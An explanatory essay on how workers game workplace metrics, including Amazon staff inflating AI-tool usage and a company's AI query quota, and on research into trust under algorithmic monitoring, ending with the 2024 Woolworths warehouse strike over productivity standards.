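*Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (Bansal, 2026), published in the Guardian in March, reported that Amazon's managers had dashboards showing how often their staff used AI tools. Some managers wanted at least 80% of their team to use them every week. One engineer said that colleagues saw such monitoring as something brought over from the company's warehouses and delivery work.

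The Financial Times reported on 12 May 2026 that Amazon employees were gaming the figures on their AI use. According to Fortune (2026), they ran an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to use more tokens, the units of text by which companies measure AI use, and climb a leaderboard. The practice was already known as "tokenmaxxing". Tom's Hardware adds that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, and that some staff raised their numbers with MeshClaw, an in-house program that can sort emails and start software updates.

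Amazon said that AI usage would not count in performance evaluations, but several employees told the Financial Times that they believed managers were watching the figures. They had some grounds for suspicion, since Bansal reported that Amazon had begun asking on promotion forms how candidates had used AI. Amazon told the Guardian that it did not instruct managers to consider AI use in evaluations. Both accounts can be true, but the belief that the figures matter is enough for staff to start gaming them.

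Tokenmaxxing was fading by July because costs were rising without a similar gain in productivity, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026). In October, Amazon urged its engineers to judge AI by its effect on customers and business results, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026). The company warned that treating token use as a target could increase costs.

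The Amazon reports rest on what employees told journalists, so they cannot show how much of the recorded AI use was fake. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured this at a large Chinese medical-device company, using the text of every question staff asked its AI assistant. In March 2025, the assistant's first month, only 14.8% of employees tried it. The company then required about 5,000 office, sales and research staff to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned those who fell short and fined repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

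The requirement got people to try the tool, and by the end of June, 59.1% had used it at least once. But among those who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries, and only 5% submitted more than 220. Each of the last working days of the month accounted for 7% to 8% of queries, compared with about 3% for each day in the first half. Of all queries, 31% were exact repeats of the employee's own earlier ones or had nothing to do with work.

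That share is a rough estimate of gaming. It includes personal questions that people might have asked without a target, and it leaves out padding that employees reworded. Employees may also repeat a question in the hope of a better answer, but Gong and colleagues point out that repeats were concentrated near the monthly deadline, which is hard to explain that way.

In July, after complaints that 200 was too demanding, headquarters lowered the target to 100 without first examining the queries. It announced the change in a memo, which some branches did not treat as binding. As a result, 19 branches switched at once, others switched later, and 15 kept the old target until the end of the year. This let the researchers compare employees on the two targets in the same month.

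| Effect of lowering the target from 200 to 100 | Estimated change per employee per month |
|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 (could be chance) |
| Sales, for sales staff only | +7% |

About 90% of the lost queries were repeated or off-task. The estimate for useful queries is less precise, with a margin of error from a loss of about 12 a month to a gain of about 6, so the lower target may have reduced useful queries too. Sales may have risen because staff stopped wasting time on the quota, but the researchers could not separate that from other explanations, such as better use of the tool. The sales figures cover just over 500 people in eight branches, and the margin of error on the 7% rise is from about 1% to 13%.

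This evidence shows that the query count stopped being a good measure of how useful the assistant was. A manager who looked only at the total would have concluded that lowering the target had damaged adoption. The complaints from the branches were more informative than the count. Targets can still be useful, since the mandate brought in people who had ignored the tool for a month.

### The ratchet effect

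Gaming usually makes recorded work look better than it was, but when targets rise with past results, people have a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect, a term from studies of Soviet planning. A factory that beat its plan could expect a higher one the next year, so its managers had reason to exceed the plan only slightly.

Suppose a picker can handle 90 items an hour comfortably and 100 by straining. The target is 85, and every month the company moves it halfway towards the picker's latest result. If the picker records 100, the next target is 92.5, which is above the comfortable pace. If the picker records 90 every month, the target goes to 87.5, then 88.75, and never passes 90. The sensible choice is to record 90. Every scan is then accurate, but the data understate what the picker could do.

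The ratchet is strongest when a worker's target depends on their own results. Amazon says its targets depend on a whole team's results. In that case, one picker in a team of 50 who goes from 90 items to 100 raises the average by only 0.2, so nobody gains much by holding back alone. Workers could slow down together, but Cheon and Erickson found little sign of collective action. Their interviewees worked fast at separate stations, so they rarely even swapped tips in person and relied on the online forums instead.

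Team targets have a different weakness, because one worker's trick raises the standard for everyone else. Suppose all 50 pickers handle 90 items an hour, and ten of them start using tricks that bring their recorded rate to 108. The average rises to 93.6. The other 40 have not slowed down, but they are now about 4% below average and more likely to be among the slowest 5%. That gives some of them a reason to learn the tricks.

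Shops can also face a downward ratchet. If a shop uses only 95 of its 100 budgeted hours in a month, head office has grounds to budget 95 next time. The manager therefore has good reason to use all 100, even if they aren't needed.

### Two shops and a 10% cut

Head office often suspects that shops pad their requests for staff hours, and tries to correct for it. Suppose two shops each need 100 hours next week. One asks for 100 and the other for 110. Head office cannot tell which shop is padding, so it cuts every request by 10%.

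| | Honest shop | Padding shop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours needed | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Hours requested | 100 | 110 | 210 |
| Hours granted | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Shortfall | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The correction leaves the honest shop ten hours short and the other one hour short, so it penalises honesty. Head office may still see it as a success, because the company pays for 21 fewer hours than the shops requested. A smaller cut would not solve the problem. Even if head office knew that the requests were ten hours too high in total, and cut both by the same percentage to remove those ten hours, the honest shop would get about 95 hours and the other about 105, although both needed 100.

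An honest manager whose request for staff hours is cut will probably ask for more next time. If head office cuts requests by 10%, a shop that needs 100 hours has to request 111. If head office notices that requests have gone up and cuts them by 20%, the shop has to request 125. The manager inflates the request defensively, to get the hours the shop needs, but the false figure distorts the data just as gaming would.

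The cut can also damage the software's data. If a program estimates how many hours each shop needs from the hours that shop used in the past, it will estimate 90 for one shop and 99 for the other. It will then recommend different staffing for two equally busy shops, and the error will continue even if nobody pads anything.

Head office could instead check each request against figures the manager does not control, such as the number of customers entering the shop and the size of the next delivery. If both shops needed 100 hours by those figures, head office could grant each of them 100, and managers would gain nothing by padding their requests. But the figures have to reflect the actual workload. If head office had looked only at sales, a Dollar General manager who needed extra hours to serve a crowd of low-spending customers would have seemed to be padding.

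### When the employer closes the loophole

Employers also respond to false data by making it harder to enter. Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues studied this from the employers' side in *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (2026). Between July 2023 and April 2024, they held 37 interviews with 17 managers who had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms, including engineers, product managers and heads of operations.

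The managers often discovered tricks by luck, sometimes a week or two after couriers started using them. Typical signs were unexplained payments or a courier who completed implausibly many orders. Managers noticed some tricks only when couriers across a whole market used them and the platform's overall figures changed.

When the managers noticed something odd, they first checked whether their own system was at fault. If a courier's phone seemed to be in the wrong place, they might compare its GPS position with its mobile signal, or ask the restaurant whether the courier had come in. They classed what they found as gaming, fraud or industrial protest. The boundaries depended partly on how much a company would tolerate, and one manager thought a healthy business should have less than 1% fraud.

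The company did not always act on fraud. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 people there knew about a lot of it but did not care, because the business was growing. Another described friction between the anti-fraud team and country heads, whose targets rewarded growth. Loopholes can therefore survive because someone inside the company benefits from the inflated figures.

When platforms did act, the new rules often applied to every courier. After some couriers repeatedly turned down orders so that the software would raise the fee, one platform capped the fee at £45 per order. Faked GPS positions led to new versions of the app and plans for a code that couriers would have to scan on arrival at the restaurant. Some couriers marked food as delivered without delivering it, so a platform introduced a two-digit code for the customer to give at the door. This cut the share of such orders from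 about 2% to about 0.2%.

These checks also take up honest couriers' time. If the handover code adds 15 seconds to each delivery, 1,000 deliveries take just over four hours longer in total. The code prevents about 18 false deliveries over that number, so couriers spend roughly 14 minutes for each false delivery prevented. Couriers paid per order earn nothing for this time. Customers and restaurants benefit, however, and so do honest couriers if customers stop suspecting them of theft.

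Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that couriers who exploit gaps in the software end up testing and debugging it for the platform, without pay. Each gap the platform closes leaves all couriers with less freedom, so individual tricks may strengthen the system. The evidence is reasonable but one-sided, because it comes from managers, who may overstate how well their countermeasures work. The study also did not measure couriers' earnings or freedom before and after each change. Platforms might have introduced face checks and delivery codes even without any gaming, to prevent ordinary fraud. The managers themselves described a "cat and mouse" contest in which couriers kept finding new gaps.

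Cheon and Erickson expected Amazon to leave most warehouse tricks alone, while the delivery platforms blocked many of their couriers' tricks. This may be because a courier who fakes a delivery costs the platform a refund, while a picker who dodges a slow route mostly hurts a colleague. If so, companies will tend to block the tricks that cost them money and tolerate the ones that hurt other workers.

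A study of Uber drivers in the journal Information Systems Research found the same cycle from the drivers' side. In the University of Göttingen interview *New Publication on "How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management"*, Martin Adam, one of the researchers, explains that drivers' responses depend on their resources. These can include an understanding of how the algorithm works, other apps to work for, or a way to make the company listen, such as documents, contacts or collective action.

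Drivers use these resources in different ways. Some "self-optimise" by choosing which rides to accept or by using loopholes until Uber closes them. Others distance themselves by depending less on one platform. Still others confront the company through complaints or protest, which Adam thinks can have more lasting effects, especially when it contributes to changes in regulation. That fits the account of Dasgupta and colleagues, because a hidden trick stops working when the company finds it, whereas a complaint has to be visible to work.

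Adam recommends that platforms treat complaints as information about bad rules and wrong decisions, and give workers a proper channel for making them. The medical-device company did something similar when it acted on its branches' objections to the 200-query target. Adam also warns that a lack of resistance does not mean drivers agree with the system, because some lack the means to resist. If the data looks clean after a platform closes a loophole, drivers may be satisfied or may simply have no alternative.

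## How monitoring by algorithm affects workers' trust

Whether workers tolerate a tracking system, complain about it or game it plausibly depends on how much they trust it. They can trust it in one respect but not another. Trust in a system's accuracy is the belief that it records and scores work correctly. Trust in its purpose is the belief that the employer uses the data for the reasons it gave, and that those reasons are acceptable. Trust in the employer is the belief that the company treats its staff decently, whether or not it uses tracking software.

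If a warehouse picker's rate falls because a conveyor jammed, the company can make the score accurate by excluding jams, but the picker may still suspect that the company collects scores to find people to dismiss. A colleague may accept that the scores are for training but know that they are wrong. An employer can repair trust in the scores' accuracy by auditing them and trust in their purpose by limiting who may see them, but neither step would do much to regain the trust of a worker who remembers a broken promise about overtime.

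Employees seem much more willing to accept monitoring when employers are open about its purpose. *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021) cites a Gartner survey in which 10% of employees in 2015 and 30% in 2018 would accept their employer tracking personal data. The figure rose to 50% where employers were open about the reason. Eurofound points to a body of research showing that excessive monitoring erodes trust in management, and *Watched but not seen* (Jansen et al., 2025) lists waning trust among its established side effects.

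That research does not show whether monitoring by software damages trust more than monitoring by a human supervisor. Studies that compare the two often measure outcomes related to trust, such as how free people feel or whether they want to quit, so many of their results are only indirect evidence about trust itself.

### When software does the judging

People generally react worse to monitoring by an algorithm than by a person, according to Schlund and Zitek's *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (2024). Their four experiments measured perceived autonomy (how free from control people felt) and several forms of resistance, including criticism, poorer performance and the intention to quit, but they did not measure trust.

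Their explanation involves trust in accuracy. People tend to believe that software judges behaviour without its context, so they feel they must act in narrow ways to avoid being misread. One student whose exams were monitored by software described trying to sit like a mannequin. People also overestimate how well others understand their intentions, which makes a human observer seem less likely to misjudge them.

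In the first experiment, 107 US adults recruited online each described one occasion when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one when a person had. In the second, 157 students brainstormed themes for a theme park in small groups on Zoom. The researchers told some groups that AI was monitoring them and others that a research assistant was. The "AI" was really a Zoom account named "AI Technology Feed". After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone listing attractions for the park.

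The third experiment repeated this with 117 people recruited at a university and removed two differences between the groups. In the second experiment, the assistant had left the online room and come back to deliver the message aloud, while the AI account had stayed and sent it in writing. In the third, both stayed in the room and sent the message in writing.

| Experiment | Measure | Algorithm | Person | Difference in standard deviations |
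|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (recalled events) | Perceived autonomy, 1 to 7 | 2.81 | 3.32 | −0.32 |
| | Wish to resist, 1 to 7 | 3.54 | 2.93 | 0.31 |
| 2 (Zoom task) | Criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% | |
| | Ideas produced alone | 6.07 | 8.37 | −0.52 |
| 3 (Zoom task, differences removed) | Perceived autonomy, 1 to 7 | 3.91 | 4.61 | −0.70 |
| | Criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% | |
| | Ideas produced alone | 6.18 | 7.74 | −0.43 |

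By convention, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so most of these differences are small to medium. One student complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate", which was fair, because the AI sent its criticism regardless of what the group had done. But the groups with a human assistant received the same undeserved criticism and objected much less.

The first experiment is weak evidence about cause, because the occasions people remembered may have differed in more than who was watching. An automated exam monitor and a friendly supervisor, for example, differ in many ways. The third experiment is much stronger evidence, since the researchers assigned people at random and changed little except the name on the screen. The gap in criticism was 12 percentage points, half its size in the second experiment. The way the assistant delivered the message may therefore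 explain part of the second experiment's result, though the smaller gap could also be due to chance.

Participants who produced fewer ideas under AI monitoring may not have been resisting it. In the third experiment, people who felt less autonomous criticised the monitoring more, but they did not produce fewer ideas. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people may have found the AI cold or had trouble concentrating. An employer looking only at output might not be able to tell a distracted worker from a defiant one. The task also had no lasting consequences for participants, most of whom were students taking part for course credit or a small payment.

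### When nobody is watching

Raveendhran and Fast reached nearly the opposite conclusion from five experiments with 3,499 people. They argue that people dislike tracking largely because they fear someone will think badly of them, and that they fear this less and feel freer when only software sees the data.

In the researchers' first experiment, 117 undergraduates chose which version of an app would track them during a test later that week. In one version an algorithm would analyse the data, and in the other a company analyst would do it. The researchers described both versions as raising performance by 65%, and 79% of the students chose the algorithm.

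The second experiment asked 215 MBA students to compare two job offers with the same pay, city and industry. Both companies made staff wear badges that recorded their social interactions, but an algorithm analysed the data at one and a person did at the other. On a seven-point scale, the students rated their likelihood of accepting the job at an average of 3.54 with the algorithm and 2.66 with the person. They also expected more autonomy under the algorithm (2.71 against 2.29), the reverse of what Schlund and Zitek found.

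Only the fifth experiment asked about trust. The researchers told 1,003 adults to imagine working in an airline's call centre that offered staff an optional tracking smartwatch. Participants rated feedback from an algorithm as more trustworthy and objective than feedback from a person, 4.56 against 4.20 out of seven. This trust in the feedback's accuracy partly explained their greater willingness to accept the watch, as did feeling less judged.

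Schlund and Zitek's account is compatible with this result if "accurate" can mean either impartial or informed about context. People may trust software not to play favourites and still doubt that it takes into account why a call ran long. A worker with a hostile supervisor would care more about favouritism, and a worker with unusual cases would care more about context.

People can also accept tracking more readily without liking it. In the fourth experiment, with 1,063 adults, 82% liked the situation described to them when the company did no tracking, compared with 47% when an algorithm did the tracking and 40% to 41% when a person did. Removing the tracking made about five times as much difference as replacing the human tracker with software.

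Among people who disliked being tracked, those tracked by an algorithm had the weakest intention to quit, and those tracked by a colleague in human resources had the strongest. But the share who disliked it differed between the groups, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable.

These experiments support causal claims about what people say they would accept, because the researchers controlled the descriptions and, in the last three, assigned them at random. Only the students in the first experiment expected to be tracked, while the other participants were responding to an imaginary employer.

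### Whether the purpose explains the disagreement

Evaluative monitoring is used to judge workers and reward or punish them, while developmental monitoring gives them feedback. Both sets of findings could be right if people want software for feedback and humans for judgement. Each team ran an experiment that can test this explanation.

In their fourth experiment, Schlund and Zitek asked 814 online participants to imagine selling products by telephone. Either an algorithm or a person would analyse a sample of their calls, either to evaluate their performance or to give them developmental feedback. In their third experiment, Raveendhran and Fast asked 1,101 employed US adults to imagine running staff training at a retailer that used tracking badges. The company would use the data either only for their own development or for business and personnel decisions.

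| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Evaluative: algorithm | Evaluative: person | Developmental: algorithm | Developmental: person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived autonomy (Schlund and Zitek) | 2.49 | 2.85 | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Intention to quit (Schlund and Zitek) | 5.20 | 4.92 | 4.34 | 4.55 |
| Acceptance of tracking (Raveendhran and Fast) | 2.91 | 2.59 | 3.28 | 2.81 |

In Schlund and Zitek's experiment, using monitoring for development rather than evaluation removed the algorithm's disadvantage relative to a human monitor. The small remaining differences favoured the algorithm and could be due to chance. Purpose also mattered more than who did the monitoring. Changing the purpose of algorithmic monitoring from evaluation to development lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points. Replacing the algorithm with a person who still evaluated workers lowered it by only 0.28 points, which could also be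 due to chance.

The purpose of the tracking does not fully explain why the two papers' findings differ. If it did, Raveendhran and Fast's participants would have preferred a human tracker when the company used the data for decisions, but they preferred the algorithm by 0.32 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3.

The papers' findings on evaluative monitoring conflict less than their titles suggest. The 0.28-point difference in intention to quit and the 0.32-point difference in acceptance point in opposite directions, but each is only about 0.18 standard deviations. The disagreement about autonomy is larger and harder to dismiss.

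The role of the software may explain some of the difference. In Schlund and Zitek's evaluative condition, the algorithm's analysis served as the evaluation, whereas in Raveendhran and Fast's study, the algorithm analysed the data but the company made the decisions. People may welcome being monitored by software but resent being evaluated by it. Raveendhran and Fast cite a 2020 study suggesting that people may find evaluation by algorithms reductive and unfair.

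The kind of data an employer records may also affect whether workers prefer to be monitored by an algorithm or a person. Workers may not want a person to see data from a badge that tracks whom they talk to all day, because it could embarrass them. They may prefer a person to judge a sales call, because that requires understanding the conversation. But in the imagined airline call centre, people preferred the algorithm just as much when the watch tracked their work as when it tracked their health. That watch was optional, though, and promised higher bonuses or better health, so participants had little reason to fear it. No experiment here varied the role of the software and the kind of data together, so these explanations are untested.

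In both papers, people responded better to monitoring meant to help them develop, whether software or a supervisor did it. Employers can rely on that finding more than on any preference between software and supervisors. But participants in an experiment have no history with the imaginary company and no reason to doubt its stated purpose. At a real company, workers' trust in the purpose depends on their trust in the employer, and some of Amazon's office staff doubted its assurance that their AI use would not affect evaluations. Schlund and Zitek warn that an employer who calls monitoring developmental and then uses it to evaluate people may face extensive backlash.

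Attitudes may also have changed since Schlund and Zitek ran their experiments. The experiments took place before ChatGPT was released, when few participants would have had much experience with software that can discuss a sales call.

### What control does to trust in the employer

In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) measured trust in the employer by letting people stake money on it. They paired 488 participants online, nearly all of them students, with 244 as workers and 244 as employers. The workers had 90 seconds to move up to 50 on-screen sliders to their exact midpoints, and both sides earned 12 points, worth 6 euro cents, for each slider placed correctly.

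Before each of five rounds, either the employer or an algorithm decided whether to control the worker. A controlled worker earned nothing unless they placed a minimum number of sliders, which was 4, 13 or 26 depending on the group. The algorithm chose at random, with equal chances, but participants did not know that.

Afterwards each pair played a trust game. The worker received 100 points and could send any number to the employer. The researchers tripled the amount sent, and the employer decided how much to return. A worker who sent all 100 points would gain only if the employer returned more than 100, so sending points made sense only for someone who trusted the employer to share.

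Workers who had been controlled were less likely to send anything. The researchers found no sign that it mattered whether the employer or the algorithm had imposed the control, although the paper's abstract mentions only control by a human. The employer had no say over control in the algorithm groups, so if this result holds up, employers do not escape blame by leaving the decision to software.

The finding depends on few people, since only 23 of the 240 workers in the analysis sent nothing. Control made no clear difference to the average amount sent, which was 56 points. A study of this size could easily miss a modest difference between human and automated control.

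The effect on work was different. Across the five rounds, workers completed about 2.4 more sliders per round (roughly 8%) when a human employer controlled them, while control by the algorithm made no difference. This contradicted the researchers' expectation, based on earlier experiments, that workers would respond to a sign of distrust with less effort. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling also cite a laboratory experiment by Strobel (2025), in which people chose higher effort when a human manager, rather than an automated process, set the threshold for a bonus.

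Human control may not have caused the performance gain that came with it. In the first round, when employers knew nothing about their workers, control did not change performance. In later rounds, employers may have decided whether to use control based on how the worker had performed so far. The evidence that control affects trust is stronger, because control in the first round also predicted who later sent nothing, and control was random in the algorithm groups. It would be stronger still if the effect were clear in the algorithm groups alone.

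Human control also lowered workers' reported motivation from 4.01 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, while the algorithm's control left it unchanged at about 3.8. A company that looked only at output would have judged human control a success, because workers placed more sliders under it, even though they felt less motivated and, in some cases, trusted the employer less.

### Surveys of people at work

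Researchers can use surveys to study people whose pay and jobs depend on an algorithm, but not to assign anyone to be monitored. For *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks through online platforms, in three waves. They treated trust, fairness and privacy concerns as judgements about whether surveillance is legitimate, so their measure of trust is closest to trust in purpose.

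Workers who perceived more algorithmic surveillance reported less trust, lower perceived fairness and more concern about privacy. These judgements were in turn related to whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it. When workers felt judged out of context (decontextualisation), the negative effects on trust and fairness were stronger, but the effect on privacy concerns was weaker.

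Workers may feel that a monitoring system that misses the circumstances of their work also knows less about them. If so, an employer cannot improve accuracy by collecting more data without also reducing workers' privacy. For example, software can score a picker's 14-minute gap more fairly if it identifies the gap as a walk to the restroom and back, but to do that it has to record the restroom visit.

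Van Zoonen and colleagues use causal language, saying that surveillance "undermines" trust. They surveyed the same people three times, which is better than once because it can show which attitudes came first. But workers who feel heavily watched may also have worse-paid tasks or clients who reject more of their work, and either could lower their trust.

Monitoring by algorithm can both lower and raise workers' trust. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling describe a 2025 survey by Chen and Chen of gig workers, who take short jobs through platforms. Algorithmic management lowered the workers' emotional trust because the platform seemed not to care about them, but it also raised trust by giving them flexibility and reducing interference from human managers.

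For *Algorithmic management and employees' work withdrawal behavior*, Gao and Pan (2026) surveyed 346 employees of Chinese internet companies between February and April 2026. Employees who reported more algorithmic management also reported withdrawing more from work, in ways that ranged from daydreaming about absence to leaving without permission. They also reported more anxiety that AI would replace them or be too hard to learn.

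Gao and Pan asked whether employees understood the system that managed them and could get information about it, but did not measure trust. Among employees who found the system opaque, a one-point rise in algorithmic management on a seven-point scale was associated with a 0.59-point rise in anxiety on a five-point scale. The rise in anxiety was about a third smaller, at 0.38 points, among those who found the system clear.

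Gao and Pan note that openness may also make people more aware of how closely the system monitors them. That would fit the finding that Turkish metalworkers felt more pressure when they knew how a system worked.

The Chinese results do not support a causal claim because Gao and Pan asked all their questions at one time, and they acknowledge that the relationships could run in reverse or both ways. Their measures of anxiety and withdrawal also overlapped heavily, so part of the link between them may come from asking about similar feelings twice.

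Shil, Rabby and colleagues (2026) reported much more positive results in *AI-enabled HRM systems in business organizations*. They asked 487 employees of 61 organisations in Bangladesh about the use of AI in recruitment, training, performance management and pay. Five weeks later, those who had reported more use of AI also reported higher satisfaction, engagement, performance and wellbeing, and were less likely to want to leave.

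In this study, the effect of the software appeared to depend on how much employees trusted it. The researchers defined trust as confidence that the systems are reliable, competent and benevolent, which combines trust in their accuracy with trust in their purpose. Employees who used AI more felt they fitted in better with the organisation, and this link was stronger for those with high trust (0.58) than for those with low trust (0.34). Among the roughly 18% of employees with the lowest trust, AI use did not clearly raise job satisfaction through this sense of fit.

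These figures probably overstate the benefit. One item measuring the use of AI asked whether the organisation used it to evaluate applicants "objectively", so people who already approved of the software were more likely to agree. Human resources managers also chose whether their organisations took part and distributed the survey. The researchers measured the use of AI five weeks before the outcomes, but they measured trust and the sense of fit at the same time. The study therefore does not show that building trust would make the software work better, although Shil and colleagues recommend that companies do so before introducing it.

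The surveys from China and Bangladesh conflict less than they seem to. Gao and Pan asked about monitoring, task allocation, scheduling and performance-based pay, while Shil and colleagues included training tools that mainly help employees. In Grudin's terms, the software in Bangladesh may have benefited more of the people who had to use it.

### Whether distrust causes resistance or follows from it

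The evidence that monitoring lowers trust is better than the evidence that low trust makes workers resist. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's experiment supports the claim that control lowers trust in the employer, though modestly. The claim that low trust leads to resistance rests mainly on van Zoonen and colleagues' survey, which measured workers' intentions rather than their actions.

Some cases seem to start with distrust. Amazon's office staff would have had less reason to pad their AI use if they had believed the company's assurance, so distrust of the purpose plausibly came first. Workers can also be dishonest for reasons unrelated to trust. A courier who fakes a delivery to keep the food, for example, may trust the platform.

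Resistance can also come before monitoring. Suppose an employee starts arriving late because of a family problem, and the manager responds with closer tracking. A survey six months later would show heavy monitoring, withdrawal and low trust, and the monitoring would appear to have caused the lateness. Gao and Pan could not use their data to distinguish this from the explanation they favour.

One worker's resistance can also lower another's trust. The delivery platforms that Dasgupta and colleagues studied often responded to some couriers' tricks by checking every courier, which an honest courier may take as a sign of suspicion. The study did not measure trust, so the effect on trust is an inference.

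The two directions can form a loop in which workers hide from monitoring and managers treat the hiding as a reason to monitor more. Anteby and Chan called this "a self-fulfilling cycle of coercive surveillance" in a 2018 study that Schlund and Zitek cite. Each side then has real evidence for its distrust, which would help explain why both can sincerely say the other started it.

Low pay, a recent round of dismissals or a bad supervisor could both lower trust and encourage resistance. These causes may matter as much as any effect that trust and resistance have on each other. Where outside causes dominate, a company that replaced its tracking software would probably see little change.

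An employer could test whether distrust causes resistance by promising workers at every site that it would not use scores for discipline. An outside auditor would then check and publish, at a random half of the sites, whether managers kept the promise. As long as managers kept it at all the sites, the main difference would be how far workers believed it. If gaming of the scores fell more at the audited sites, trust would be a likely cause. Making the promise at only half the sites would be a weaker test, since gaming might fall there simply because a low score no longer carried a penalty, whether or not workers trusted the company more.

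A different test is needed for the reverse effect, in which workers' resistance lowers trust by prompting more monitoring. A delivery platform planning a new check in response to some couriers' tricks could introduce it first in randomly chosen cities, and survey couriers with clean records in all its cities before and after. If their trust fell only where the check had started, the platform would know that its response to the tricks had reduced the trust of couriers who hadn't used them.

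## Unions, strikes and employers' responses

A warehouse worker can hide a bathroom break by opening a menu screen, but the rule that penalises breaks stays in force. Changing the rule usually takes a group. Some groups of workers have stopped employers from using speed data to punish people automatically, or won a say over new software. Many others have won nothing, and some employers watch closely for further collective action.

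### The limits of acting alone

Sum, Shi and Fox (2025), in *It's Always a Losing Game*, studied how people in many kinds of job cope with monitoring. They analysed 200 posts from 2019 to 2022, chosen at random from 783 relevant ones on nine work-related Reddit forums. They also interviewed ten workers and managers in six countries.

The title quotes a post about companies that compare each worker with the average, a standard that rises when everyone speeds up. The people in the study eased the pressure in many ways, such as comparing notes with colleagues, standing where the cameras could not see them, slowing down, or keeping the computer mouse moving so that they looked busy. One poster had built a mouse-moving machine from a fan, a steel bar, a plastic box and a rock.

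These tactics helped some workers much more than others. A factory worker's screen turned red whenever a task ran a few seconds over, so the worker turned it to face the back of the machine, confident that the company would not fire skilled operators who worked for low pay. A marketing coordinator in Mexico, who worked remotely for an American agency, had to keep her tracker on to be paid. A customer support worker in the United States only sometimes pretended that her webcam was broken, because she had seen colleagues fired for keeping theirs off.

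Posters most often suggested quitting. That works for a person who has a better job to go to, but their replacement will work under the same software. Few people in the study had found help elsewhere. A telephone interviewer for the Canadian government had a union, but it achieved little on monitoring, and the employer could decline to renew a short contract. One poster contacted 20 employment lawyers about a spouse's unpaid wages. Most never replied, and the rest said the case was not worth the effort.

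Reddit's users are younger, more often male and better educated than the workforce. The researchers also searched for words such as "spy" and "bossware", which people who like their monitoring rarely use. Workers who had solved the problem through a union would have had less reason to post. The study is therefore good evidence of what people try, but it is a poor guide to how often their methods work.

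Some workers went from complaining privately to encouraging their colleagues. After strangers on Reddit told the marketing coordinator that she deserved better, she urged her colleagues on WhatsApp to take breaks without feeling guilty about the timer. But she was afraid to raise the matter with her boss, so the employer never had to respond.

### What a group can change

Suppose a company compares each of 50 pickers with the team's average of 90 items an hour. A picker with a sore back who slows to 80 is about 11% below the average and may get a warning. If all 50 slow to 80, the average falls to 80 and nobody is behind. But a secret slowdown is hard to sustain, because each picker could get ahead by working a little faster than the others, and head office would notice the drop. An open agreement on the target is more stable, because no picker has to rely on the other 49 to keep to the slower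 pace.

Similarly, a worker can hide one idle half hour, but only a rule can stop managers from issuing warnings for idle time. Most workers learn of a new system when it is installed, and by then an individual can only choose whether to keep the job.

### The Woolworths strike

In early 2024 the Australian supermarket group Woolworths introduced a "Coaching and Productivity Framework" in its warehouses, where workers wore headsets that gave them tasks and monitored their productivity. The New Daily's *Why Woolworths workers can’t sleep at night* (2024) explains that the company set a standard time for each task and expected everyone to meet it. Warehouse staff had worked with such "pick rates" before, but managers could not enforce the goal of 100% until the Framework made it a requirement.

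A blocked aisle or a flat battery could push a good picker below the target unless Woolworths excluded the lost time. The company said it did allow for "gap times" such as unavoidable delays, fatigue and rest breaks, so part of the dispute was over whether those allowances were large enough.

Workers who fell short could expect a talk with a manager and then 12 weeks of coaching, during which a manager followed them around with a checklist. The United Workers Union said warnings would follow, with dismissal in as little as 12 weeks. It argued that people would skip safety steps to keep up, and that a uniform standard ignored differences in ability.

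Woolworths replied that the standards were safe by design. In The New Daily's *Workers strike over wages and ‘stopwatch’ system* (2024), its logistics arm describes them as the time a reasonably skilled person needs at a safe pace they can sustain for a whole shift. Pregnant, disabled or injured workers could get exemptions. In one respect this is fairer than Amazon's practice of comparing colleagues and disciplining the slowest, because everyone can pass. But it is fair only if the standard times are right, and workers reported that they did not know how the company calculated the rate and that it seemed to change. A doctoral researcher who also worked with the union reported these complaints, and the account does not show how many workers shared them.

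The union took the matter to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, in April 2024, and by October the company had paused the Framework. Bringing it back would have affected about 8,000 permanent workers at 15 warehouses. On 21 November, more than 1,500 workers at three warehouses in Victoria and one in New South Wales began an indefinite strike over the Framework and pay.

| | What the union wanted | What the company offered or argued | What the settlement contained |
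|---|---|---|---|
| The Framework | Its abolition | Standards were safe, with exemptions and allowances | A new clause that, according to the union, ends automatic punishment for slow work |
| Pay | Rises above inflation and at least A$38 an hour for everyone | A rise above inflation, with pay about 40% over the legal minimum for the industry | About 11% over three years, varying by site |

Woolworths and the union described the pay claim very differently. Woolworths Group (2024) put it at more than 25% immediately, followed by 15% in years two and three, while the company was trying to keep food affordable. If that was the claim, the union settled for far less, accepting 11% over three years, or about 3.5% a year. A rival union that also represented staff at the Melbourne South warehouse had endorsed an earlier offer.

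Woolworths also tried to reopen Melbourne South, the most important of the four sites, during the strike. It contacted almost three-quarters of the staff and reported that 72% of them wanted to return to work, which is at most about 54% of the whole team. The people it did not reach may have included the firmest strikers, and staff may have hesitated to tell their employer that they wanted to stay out. Even so, the figure suggests that support for the strike was far from unanimous. The Fair Work Commission then ruled that the picket lines were unlawful, according to AAP, the Australian news agency, though the union denied that the picketers were affiliated with it.

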